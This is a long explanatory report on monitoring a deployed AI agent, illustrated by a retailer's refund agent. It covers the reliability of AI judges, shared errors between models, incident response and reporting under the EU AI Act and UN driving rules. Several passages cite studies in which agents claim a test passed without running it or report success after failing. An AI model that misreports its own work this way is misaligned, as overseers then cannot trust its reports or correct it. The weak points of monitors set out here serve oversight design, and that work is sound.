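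When the departure rate is 0.5%, the same 400 labels give a margin of roughly 0.7 points. The untuned method increases it to 1.4 points, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than information. Tuning reduces *λ* to about 0.18 and the margin to 0.63 points, but only about 76 extra labels would achieve the same improvement. The retailer would do better to have staff read the flagged cases.

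Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two kinds of correction on real data. They took between 414 and 494 human comparisons for each of three pairs of chatbots, treated a random 10% as labelled, and used two AI judges for the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave 90% confidence intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from the Rogan–Gladen formula were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of much use. Without correction, the judges' rates were sometimes so biased that the intervals never contained the true value.

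These were chatbot preferences, split almost evenly, and the judges were weak, so the difference would be smaller with a good judge. The choice of method also depends on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference requires labels from the same population as the cases it estimates. A retailer that labels a fresh random sample every month meets this condition. The older formula is mainly useful when the retailer cannot label new cases and has good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed.

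### How judges perform on agent traces

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) was one of the first large tests of LLM judges on agent traces. Experts labelled the traces of web agents for success, side effects and repeated steps. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) was a similar test for phone agents. Nine annotators labelled 931 traces as successes or failures, with two to four people on each trace. The researchers then tried six judging methods with each of five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and a simple method that showed the model 48 screenshots did about as well as the more elaborate ones.

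Wang and colleagues also found that one model tended to reject tasks the agent had completed, while another tended to accept failures. If a retailer switched between two such models, its measured departure rate could jump even though the agent behaved as before. About half of the traces in this test were failures, so an accuracy of 91% would not apply to a shop where departures are rare.

Raw agreement between a judge and a trusted check can be misleading for the same reason. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a formal check of whether agents' answers had support in the trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge found support in only 6.4% of answers and the formal check in 20.9%, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that removes chance agreement:

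*κ* = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so this judge and the formal check agreed little beyond chance.

A single judge's accuracy can also vary from one limit to another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with long-term memory on 855 cases. The judge flagged 156 cases as breaches of confidentiality, of which 61 were, and missed one. It flagged 81 as actions without authorisation, of which 55 were, and missed nine. The team therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each limit.

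False alarms can be much more common than that. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that booked flights in a simulation. A judge assessed compliance with four policies that fixed rules could not easily express. In a check of 207 cases, the judge flagged 77%, while people found violations in 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. After seeing these results, the researchers rescored every method with fixed rules.

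A simple classifier can detect some failures better than an AI judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to detect cases in which an agent reports success but has failed. When each method could flag 10% of the traces from a simulated customer service, a small classifier trained on word frequencies caught 72% of these cases. The best AI judge caught 13%, hardly more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. The classifier needed labelled examples, and half of its flags were false. A retailer with a few hundred labelled failures could still try such a classifier before paying for an AI judge.

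Judges may be more reliable for averages than for single cases. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a judge and two experts rated agents' plans for experiments. On one skill, the judge's average for each model correlated with the two experts' averages at 0.86 and 0.92. For single traces, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.72, close to the 0.65 between the experts themselves. So a trend in the judge's monthly figures can be informative even when any one flag is doubtful, as long as the judge's errors are not all in the same direction.

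The study by Zhang, Wang and Lei comes closest to the retailer's situation. They work for the vendor of an agent that takes food and drink orders, and they compared its built-in AI judge with a human review of full transcripts. The customers were simulated, and many of the test conversations were difficult. In one batch, the AI judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In the batch with the 23 defects, it caught none.

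The judge model detected many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected faults, and 114 of them described errors with order confirmation or the shopping cart. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under tone of voice. The automated check did not use these scores anyway, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The vendor could probably catch much more with the same model by adding the missing categories and having a person read the notes.

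Other problems were harder for the judge to detect because they developed over several messages. For example, a customer might say "confirm my order" after two unrelated questions, and the agent might confirm the wrong order. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists further weaknesses of judges when they assess traces, including a tendency to miss wrong values in a tool call. A refund to the wrong order is one such mistake, and a fixed rule that compares order numbers will catch it more reliably than a judge.

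### Models that make the same mistakes

A second AI judge may miss the same departures as the first. If two judges each miss 10% of the 200 departures and their mistakes are independent, about two departures will be missed by both. If the second judge instead misses half of the 20 that the first one missed, ten will be missed by both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came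 from different companies.

These shared errors affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same kind of favouritism with 9 judges and 39 models. The judges decided from their own knowledge whether free-text answers were correct. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. A weaker link (0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge) remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which may raise both a model's score and its similarity to a good judge. The researchers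 also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Both studies used exam questions and older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges reading traces. However, a small test with newer models gives little reassurance. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of three models from different companies (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3). The committee agreed with people on 24 of 30 runs from one benchmark, but it found only one of the five violations that people had found.

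The retailer should still choose a judge from a different company than the agent's model, since that removes one source of shared errors. It can reduce these errors further by including the relevant facts in the judge's question. Suppose the agent tells customers that they have only 60 days to complain about faulty goods. A judge that relies on its own knowledge of consumer law may make the same mistake. If the question includes the legal period, the judge only has to compare two numbers.

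### Finding uses that nobody listed

A judge covers only the questions the team gives it. To find uses outside those questions, the retailer can have a model group the month's traces without a fixed list of categories.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which are closer together for similar summaries, and uses them to form groups. A model titles each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, the system assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the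 invented conversations were probably tidier than real ones.

Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used the system to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, and banned the accounts. In the retailer's case, the method might find 300 conversations in which customers ask whether a damaged heater is still safe to use. The judge would not have flagged them, because it had no question about safety advice. The team would then have to decide whether the agent may give such advice, and add a limit and a question for the judge.

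*TraceDance* (2026) applied a similar approach to 20,000 sessions with two agent programs. A fast model extracted behaviour that seemed undesirable, a stronger model grouped it, and people selected and reviewed the recurring kinds. The final catalogue had 28 kinds, including claiming that a test had passed without running it. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated a method that social scientists use to build categories from interviews. Across six collections of traces, the categories covered 73% to 91% of the kinds of failure people had listed, and some they had missed.

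Up to about a quarter of the known kinds of failure were therefore still absent, and rare ones are the easiest to lose. To protect users' privacy, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, which could hide a new kind of fraud by six customers. The retailer could set a lower minimum for its own analysis, but more staff would then see details about identifiable people. In *LumiMAS* (2025), people who checked free-form labels found them relevant, but similar cases had different labels. A problem with 40 cases might then appear as four small groups that nobody investigates.

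### Drafting findings for a person to confirm

Once a judge has flagged a case, the same model or another one can draft the finding. A useful draft states which limit the agent may have broken, quotes the messages and tool results that suggest it did, and includes any evidence that it didn't. If the agent was flagged for giving credit advice, for example, the draft might quote its suggestion to "spread the cost" and note that the customer had asked for the page on payment plans. The reviewer can then go straight to the relevant part of the trace.

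The draft also needs a way to leave a case undecided. *OpenClawBench* (2026) sends a trace to human review if the evidence is incomplete, two categories seem to fit, or no category fits the failure. It keeps these cases separate and uses them to improve the categories. If the retailer's model had to choose yes or no every time, the team would lose these signs that a limit is unclear.

A reviewer who does not open the trace may accept a draft because it is well written. To find out how often this happens, the retailer could have staff decide some cases before they see the draft, then compare the results. It could also assign someone to argue against each finding. In a study by Zhang, Wang and Lei, a reviewer instructed to refute suspected problems confirmed 85 of 147 and explicitly rejected 22.

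Confirmed and rejected findings can help identify problems beyond the single case. At Pinterest, experts study widely viewed items that the AI labeller repeatedly marks as violations. They decide whether the policy is ambiguous, a new threat has appeared or the labeller is wrong, because each problem needs a different fix.

### Checking AI with AI

The main argument for AI review is that it covers every case. Staff who read 400 random cases a month would find about two of the 200 departures, possibly weeks later. An AI judge could flag 180 of them within a day. Full coverage also helps small groups of customers, such as those who write in Polish, because a random sample contains few of their cases.

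There is little independent evidence from companies that use AI to review all their customer contacts. Pinterest provides some related evidence, though its system labels samples of posts instead of all customer conversations. Dobi and colleagues report that the system labels more than a million items a day, costs about 95% less per label than human review, and comes within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. These are the company's own figures, and judging a post may be easier than judging a long trace.

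The retailer would be checking one language model with another, which may miss the same errors. The research on shared errors supports this concern, and using several models only partly addresses it. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions. Some companies seem to have become more cautious about automated evaluation. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of 140 readers and panel members in August. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 56% said their organisation allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone or was working towards it, down from 75% in July. The respondents chose to take part and differed between the two months, so the drop may not reflect companies in general.

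The best answer to the objection is to measure the judge against evidence that does not come from a model. Each month, staff should label a random sample of all cases, including those that the judge passed. The 39,024 passed cases in the example contain only 20 departures, so a sample of 400 has about an 81% chance of containing none. If the judge had stopped working altogether, though, the sample would probably include at least one of the 200 departures and so reveal the failure. Planted cases test the judge's sensitivity more directly.

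Fixed rules should check whatever they can, such as amounts, dates and order numbers, because they do not share a language model's mistakes. Results from outside the trace, such as warehouse inspections and customer complaints, can reveal departures from the intended purpose that the agent, the judge and the staff all treated as proper.

With these safeguards, AI review is clearly better than a small human sample for finding departures, but it is less suitable as the only basis for saying that there are few of them. If the retailer can afford human labels for only some of its limits, it should prioritise those where a missed departure would do the most harm, and report the judge's results for the others as unvalidated.

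## Responding to departures and reporting them

Once a departure is found, someone has to stop it by restricting the agent, then find out what went wrong, repair it and check the repair. The following example applies these steps to the refund agent, starting with an alarm about its limit of €200 per order.

### One alarm from start to finish

The nightly comparison of the payment ledger with the order database lists two purchases that were each refunded more than €200 in total. This should be impossible, because the payment service checks the total before each refund.

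To confirm the alarms, a reviewer checks both cases against the ledger and the orders, since the agent's own summary could contain the same mistake. The first alarm is false because an employee had approved the larger refund by hand. In the second case, a customer had bought a lamp and a mirror together. The agent refunded €180 for the lamp and, three days later, €170 for the mirror, and nobody approved the excess.

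**Severity.** The reviewer now needs to know how much harm the fault has done, how fast the harm is growing, whether the retailer can undo it, and whether somebody could exploit the fault. The ledger shows 23 such purchases in nine days. Their refunds exceeded the limit by about €3,100 in total, or roughly €14 an hour, and no customer is worse off. But all 23 purchases arrived in more than one parcel, which a dishonest customer could easily arrange.

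The retailer receives about 20 damage claims a day on purchases with several parcels. The reviewer has four ways to limit the harm while her colleagues look for the cause.

| Measure | What changes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The agent can no longer handle claims on these purchases | Staff handle 20 more claims a day from start to finish |
| Human approval | The agent prepares these refunds and an employee releases them | About 100 minutes of work a day |
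| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier configuration | Useless if the fault lies elsewhere |
| Shutdown | The agent handles no claims | Staff take over about 1,300 cases a day, or 110 hours of work |

A colleague suggests a rollback because a new configuration went live on Monday. But the first excess refund is nine days old, so the new configuration cannot have caused it. The reviewer chooses human approval instead. Before anyone changes anything else, the team saves a copy of the configuration, the payment rules and the traces so it can reproduce the fault later.

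To find the cause, the team checks its dated list of changes and sees that the warehouse switched to new software nine days ago. The software adds a letter to the order number for each parcel, so order 60417 became 60417-A and 60417-B. The payment rule treated these as two orders and allowed €200 for each. The team confirms this by running an old claim through a test copy of the rule, with and without the letter. Rewriting the agent's instructions would not have fixed the fault, because the agent had only requested refunds that the rule allowed. The fault also had an organisational cause, as the warehouse staff did not know that a payment limit depended on their order numbers.

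The team corrects the fault by changing the rule so that it adds up refunds by purchase. It also lists the warehouse software in the agent's inventory entry, so that the agent's owner hears about the next change to the software before it happens. When the team runs the new rule on the past 90 days of traces, the rule blocks the 23 excess refunds and no proper ones. A bigger repair might require a new assessment of the agent. If the fault had cost customers money, the retailer would also have to find and repay them, since repairing the rule only helps future customers.

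**Checking the correction.** Before the repair, 23 of about 180 claims on these purchases (12.8%) led to an excess refund. At that rate, the chance of no excess refunds in the next *n* claims would be (1 − 0.128)^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 22. One or two days without an excess refund are therefore enough to show that the repair lowered the rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is now below 1%, the team needs 299 claims in a row without an excess refund, which takes about 15 days.

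Employees keep approving these refunds during the 15 days. The team has to count what the rule would have let through without their review, because their corrections would otherwise make a broken rule look sound.

### Levels, owners and powers

The reviewer could act that morning because the retailer had already decided what she was allowed to do. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment and including in it alert thresholds, the people responsible, escalation routes and the criteria for rolling back or retiring a system. Part of the plan for the refund agent might look like this.

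| Level | Example | Who acts, and how soon | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One unclear explanation to a customer | Reviewer, within five working days | Correct the case |
| 2 | Repeated refunds above the limit | Reviewer on duty, the same day | Narrow permissions or require approval |
| 3 | Rapid loss of money, leaked customer data, or danger to a person | Anyone on duty, within 15 minutes | Stop the agent first and investigate afterwards |

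Some thresholds can be numerical. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of a medical AI system that triggers an alert when its accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups of patients. A retailer that copies such a threshold still has to consider how much harm its own customers would suffer from differences just below it, which would not trigger an alert.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some hospitals assign three people to each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they can interpret an alarm better than any one of them could alone. But if all three must agree before anyone can stop the system, each may wait for the others, so one of them should be able to stop it alone. Many hospitals have had no such arrangement. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*,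 an interview study, found that most institutions used ad hoc methods. One interviewee recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first remedy was to check each model once a year.

The US trading firm Knight Capital had no planned response when its trading software failed on 1 August 2012. The software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designated such emails as alarms and staff did not act on them. Staff then made the losses worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. A tested way to cut the software off from the market would have been more useful than a hurried rollback.

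Delay was very expensive for Knight Capital, but needless shutdowns also do harm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *h* the harm per hour if it is, and *c* the hourly cost of a restriction that would prevent this harm. Restricting the agent before anyone has confirmed the alarm is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose one alarm in five is real. A shutdown delays about 55 cases an hour, and if each delay costs €2 in staff time and lost goodwill, *c* is about €110. The harm would have to exceed €550 an hour to justify a shutdown, and the fault with the parcels cost only €14. Approving 20 refunds a day costs about €2 an hour, so it is worthwhile if the harm exceeds €10 an hour. If a gang were collecting €200 every two minutes, or €6,000 an hour, even a 2% chance that the alarm was real would justify a shutdown.

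The formula is less useful when the harm is hard to price or impossible to undo, such as an injury, and the retailer should then stop the agent on weaker evidence. The formula also doesn't account for the effect of repeated false alarms on an organisation. After the fifth needless shutdown in a month, a manager may well raise the threshold or no longer allow the night shift to stop the agent. One compromise is to let anyone on duty stop the agent but only its owner restart it, and to review each stop afterwards without blaming an employee for one that was reasonable but turned out to be unnecessary.

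### When human approval works

Human approval suited the parcel fault because the fault affected only 20 claims a day. If the retailer wanted approval for all of the agent's refunds, about 1,000 a day, reviewing them at the same five minutes each would take 83 hours. Three employees working seven hours each would have 76 seconds per refund, which is enough to check that the amount looks plausible but hardly enough to read the conversation or compare photos.

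An employee also needs information that the failed check lacked. Suppose the approval screen shows the mirror from order 60417-B, a refund of €170 and the note "total for this order: €170". Any careful employee would approve it, because the screen calculates the total using the same broken rule as the check. The screen has to show all refunds on the purchase.

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the evidence to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These were specialists examining the actual images, so an employee who releases refunds based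 on a short summary may well do worse. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that people who rely on a system for long enough can gradually lose the skill they need to correct it.

*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a more favourable example from a hospital's radiology department, where the AI sometimes missed findings that the human reader caught, and vice versa. For its largest refunds, the retailer could similarly have an employee decide each claim before seeing the agent's decision.

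Approval can also become pointless when decisions must be made quickly. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) proposes giving reviewers protected time, having them available at least five days a week and keeping the backlog to two weeks at most. That may be enough for reviewing old records, but the retailer promises refunds within five days. As the queue grows, employees will feel pressure to approve faster, and if the system releases refunds automatically after a deadline, those nobody has reviewed are paid as if they had been approved. For faster decisions, such as blocking a payment during an attack, only an automatic rule can act in time.

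The retailer can test whether approval has become a formality by planting refunds that employees ought to refuse and counting how many they release, or by checking how long each decision takes. A low refusal rate alone is weak evidence of this, since the agent may be right nearly every time. But if an employee releases 15 of 20 planted refunds, the retailer should restrict the agent's permissions instead of relying on approval.

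### The framework at Stanford Health Care

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) is one of the more complete published accounts of how an organisation connects monitoring to action. It describes a framework used by Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, that starts from a requirement to take specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended. Each system has a plan that states which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do.

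The framework has three parts. The table's example metrics come from *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Stanford's language-model system ChatEHR. The last column follows a summary of the framework on a vendor's page, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which also mentions monthly, quarterly and yearly reviews.

| Part | What it asks | Examples of metrics | Who is responsible |
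|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Does the system run, and does it receive the right data? | Response times, failed requests | Data and DevOps engineers |
| Performance | Are its outputs accurate? | Agreement by clinicians, results on labelled cases | Data scientists and informaticists |
| Impact | Do patients or clinicians benefit? | Follow-up for flagged patients, time saved | Business analysts and business owners |

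ChatEHR runs seven automations, each performing a fixed task on patients' records. One looks for hospital patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to a hospice. If clinicians had judged every suggestion, about 16 in 100 would have led to a referral (0.81 × 0.20). A better model could recover few of the missing referrals, because most are lost after the clinician has agreed with the suggestion. Someone would have to examine what happens after that point, including whether the hospital has places for these patients. Shah and colleagues mention that it has no dedicated hospice unit.

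OwnYourAI describes a similar case with a model that estimates patients' risk of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The model's impact metrics did not meet their thresholds, so the hospital changed the workflow around the model, and more of the patients were then examined further.

Thresholds have to differ between systems. A third automation searches for infections after surgery and flags even doubtful cases so that it misses few infections. Its target is a 10% confirmation rate, meaning that trained reviewers confirm an infection in 10% of the cases it flags. A 10% confirmation rate for the hospice automation would be a reason to restrict it or switch it off.

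Shah and colleagues also report no performance figure for the automation that finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, because the hospital introduced it before consistently collecting clinicians' feedback. The hospital did estimate its financial benefit, at more than $2 million a year. An organisation in that position can estimate what it would lose by switching the system off but not how often the system is wrong, which makes it harder to decide to stop using it.

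ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record, so the team cannot prepare a labelled answer for every question. Only about 5% of users give feedback. The team therefore analysed a 10% sample of conversations and found an average of 2.33 statements per summary that were unsupported or contradicted by the record. Executives had approved the hospital-wide launch after seeing a similar figure, 2.49, from the pilot. Clinicians must watch a training video that tells them to verify answers before using them for decisions. The hospital therefore relies on human checking, which has the weaknesses already described.

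Keyes and colleagues admit that the framework takes effort and money that smaller health systems may lack. They also found it difficult to fit monitoring into an organisation whose departments have conflicting priorities and define success differently. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) reports that Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, wants to find unsuccessful uses of AI and end them quickly. That requires people to agree on what counts as unsuccessful before they see the results. All this evidence comes from Stanford or from summaries of its work, and none of it compares hospitals with and without the framework, so it shows that such a system is workable, but not that it makes patients safer.

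### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Organisations must also report some departures externally. The AI Act's reporting duties cover high-risk systems, so suppose the retailer also uses an agent to screen job applicants and discovers that it has rejected everyone over 55.

The retailer, as deployer, must inform the vendor first and then the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Under Article 26, the retailer must also suspend the agent if using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the vendor, as provider, must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it has reason to believe that the system breaks the Act, and must inform the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the vendor must also investigate the causes with the deployer that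 reported it, and inform the authorities.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
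| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadlines are outer limits, so in the hiring case the vendor has up to 15 days but must report immediately if it establishes on day 4 that the agent probably caused the rejections. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the company knew it was reportable, so an authority can see how much time passed between them.

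Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable, and its reporting obligations then apply to the deployer, according to the law firm Freshfields. The retailer therefore needs an emergency contact at the vendor and someone who can write the report without the vendor's help.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement could conflict with the duty to act quickly. Cutting off the hiring agent's access to applications is safer than editing its instructions, because it stops the harm and leaves the evidence intact.

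The definition of a serious incident covers harm that has occurred, so a near miss probably falls outside Article 73, even if it reveals a fault that the provider must correct under Article 20. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

The two articles also take effect at different times. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026, while the *Article 20* page gives the later dates that the Digital Omnibus set. The rules that classify systems as high-risk also take effect on those later dates, so authorities would probably find it hard to enforce Article 73 before then.

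### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* explains that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and must monitor and report on how their vehicles perform on the road. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.

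The rules depend heavily on what happens after approval. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. One reason is that serious crashes are so rare that a manufacturer would have to drive an impractical distance before release to demonstrate safety by mileage alone.

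According to GlobalAutoRegs, an annex to the UN regulation covers reportable occurrences, and an accompanying guidance document contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. Earlier UN guidelines distinguished short-term reports on single serious occurrences from periodic reports on a manufacturer's whole fleet. Since June 2025, US rules have given companies five days to report the most serious crashes of automated vehicles.

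Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) explain in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the British government, why a regulator would want more than crash reports. They propose collecting data on collisions, near misses, safety-related violations such as running a red light, and other violations that obstruct traffic. Collisions are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. Near misses are much more frequent and may warn of harm to come, so they are classed as leading indicators, though Perren and colleagues caution that nobody had yet established how well they predict it.

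The reports are most useful when someone compares them with the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer's case assumes at most one near miss with a pedestrian per million kilometres, and its cars report nine in 3 million kilometres. If the assumption were true, the chance of nine or more would be about 0.4%, so the manufacturer has to find out why there were so many. It might discover that most of the near misses happened beside parked vans, lower the cars' speed on such streets, and revise the argument and evidence in the safety case. Under the scheme Perren and colleagues propose, the regulator can also impose new requirements or update the vehicle's approval. A proposed clarification to the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also links monitoring, reporting and analysing occurrences to updating and improving the system.

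The manufacturer's data may be incomplete, so Perren and colleagues also want regulators to use reports from the police and the public. In San Francisco in October 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the US road safety regulator left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

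The taxi was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, so containment measures need testing too. Containment is harder for a whole fleet, because cars with the same software can fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. A retailer can stop its refund agent and leave customers waiting for their money, but a fleet operator also has to get the stopped cars off the road. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for simultaneous failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

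## Changes to the system and when it must be assessed again

The retailer changed the approved system when it repaired the payment rule after the parcel fault. Many other events, such as a new release of the language model, also change the system. After each change, the retailer has to decide which of its earlier results still hold.

An approval is based on tests of one version doing one job. If the retailer approved configuration 37 for refunds on damaged goods, its evidence covers that combination of model, instructions, tools and reference material, used for that purpose. The approval should name both the configuration and the use, because nobody can tell from "refund agent: approved" alone when the approval has lapsed.

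A change rarely invalidates all the evidence. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The retailer can do the same if it has recorded which parts of the system each test depends on. For example, the payment service's check of the €200 limit works the same way whichever model requests the refund.

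### Five kinds of change

| Change | How the retailer can notice it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model from the supplier | Release number in each trace; fixed test claims run every day | Everything that depends on the model's judgement |
| Edited instructions or tools | Comparison of the live files and permissions with the approved ones | The limits that the edit touches, plus a short general test |
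| Learning or memory during use | Regular copies of the memory | Decisions and privacy with the current memory |
| Changed surroundings | Notices from the owners of connected systems; tests of the inputs | Rules and data that depend on the changed part |
| New use by the deployer | Logs of who reads the agent's output; conversations with staff | The purpose, the limits and nearly all the results |

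Suppliers do not always announce a new model, so it helps to run the same 50 invented claims every morning and look for answers that change. Once the retailer knows about a new model, it can rerun old claims whose correct answers it already has.

Suppose both models decide 930 of 1,000 such claims correctly and 28 wrongly. The old model alone is right on another 30, and the new model alone on the remaining 12, so accuracy has fallen from 96.0% to 94.2%. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the retailer had instead tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 claims, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Replaying the same claims therefore detects a loss of accuracy with fewer labels.

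A replay cannot show how customers will respond to the new model. If the new model asks for a receipt where the old one asked for a photo, the old conversation doesn't contain the customer's reply to that request. The retailer therefore also needs to try the new model on live claims, for example on 5% of them for two weeks. Staff should measure the AI judge again at the same time.

Edits are easier to notice, because a program can compare the live instructions and permissions with the approved copy every hour, but their effects are harder to predict. An instruction to be more sympathetic to upset customers may lead the agent to pay angry people more readily than polite ones, so even a small edit calls for a general test. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risks also includes changes to safeguards and human oversight. If the retailer no longer has an employee release the largest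 refunds, it has changed the arrangement it approved, even though the software is the same.

An agent that keeps notes from one case to the next can start to behave differently without any release or edit. Suppose the refund agent records that several claims from one apartment block were false, and later treats claims from everyone who lives there as suspect. The retailer can detect this by comparing the agent's decisions on the same old claims with and without the memory. It should also check whether the notes carry one customer's details into another's case. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority wants organisations to separate agents' memory between users and limit how long they keep it. The refund agent could probably do without such memory, since the order database holds most of what it needs.

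A change in a system's surroundings can undermine its test results even if the system itself stays the same. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a ward system from another vendor uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. The risk system's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score now means something different, so the ward system may raise its alarms less reliably. The hospital has to retest the ward system, and it will only know this if its inventory lists which systems use each other's outputs.

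When a deployer starts using the system for a new purpose, the change is harder to notice than any other, because all the technical records can stay the same. It also requires the most retesting, since results from one job may be of little use in predicting how well the system will do another.

### When a change is a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, some changes to high-risk systems have legal consequences. Before releasing such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's high-risk requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with those requirements or modifies the intended purpose the provider assessed.

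A high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new assessment, even if only its current deployer goes on using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. That page still shows the wording from before the Digital Omnibus amended the article. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

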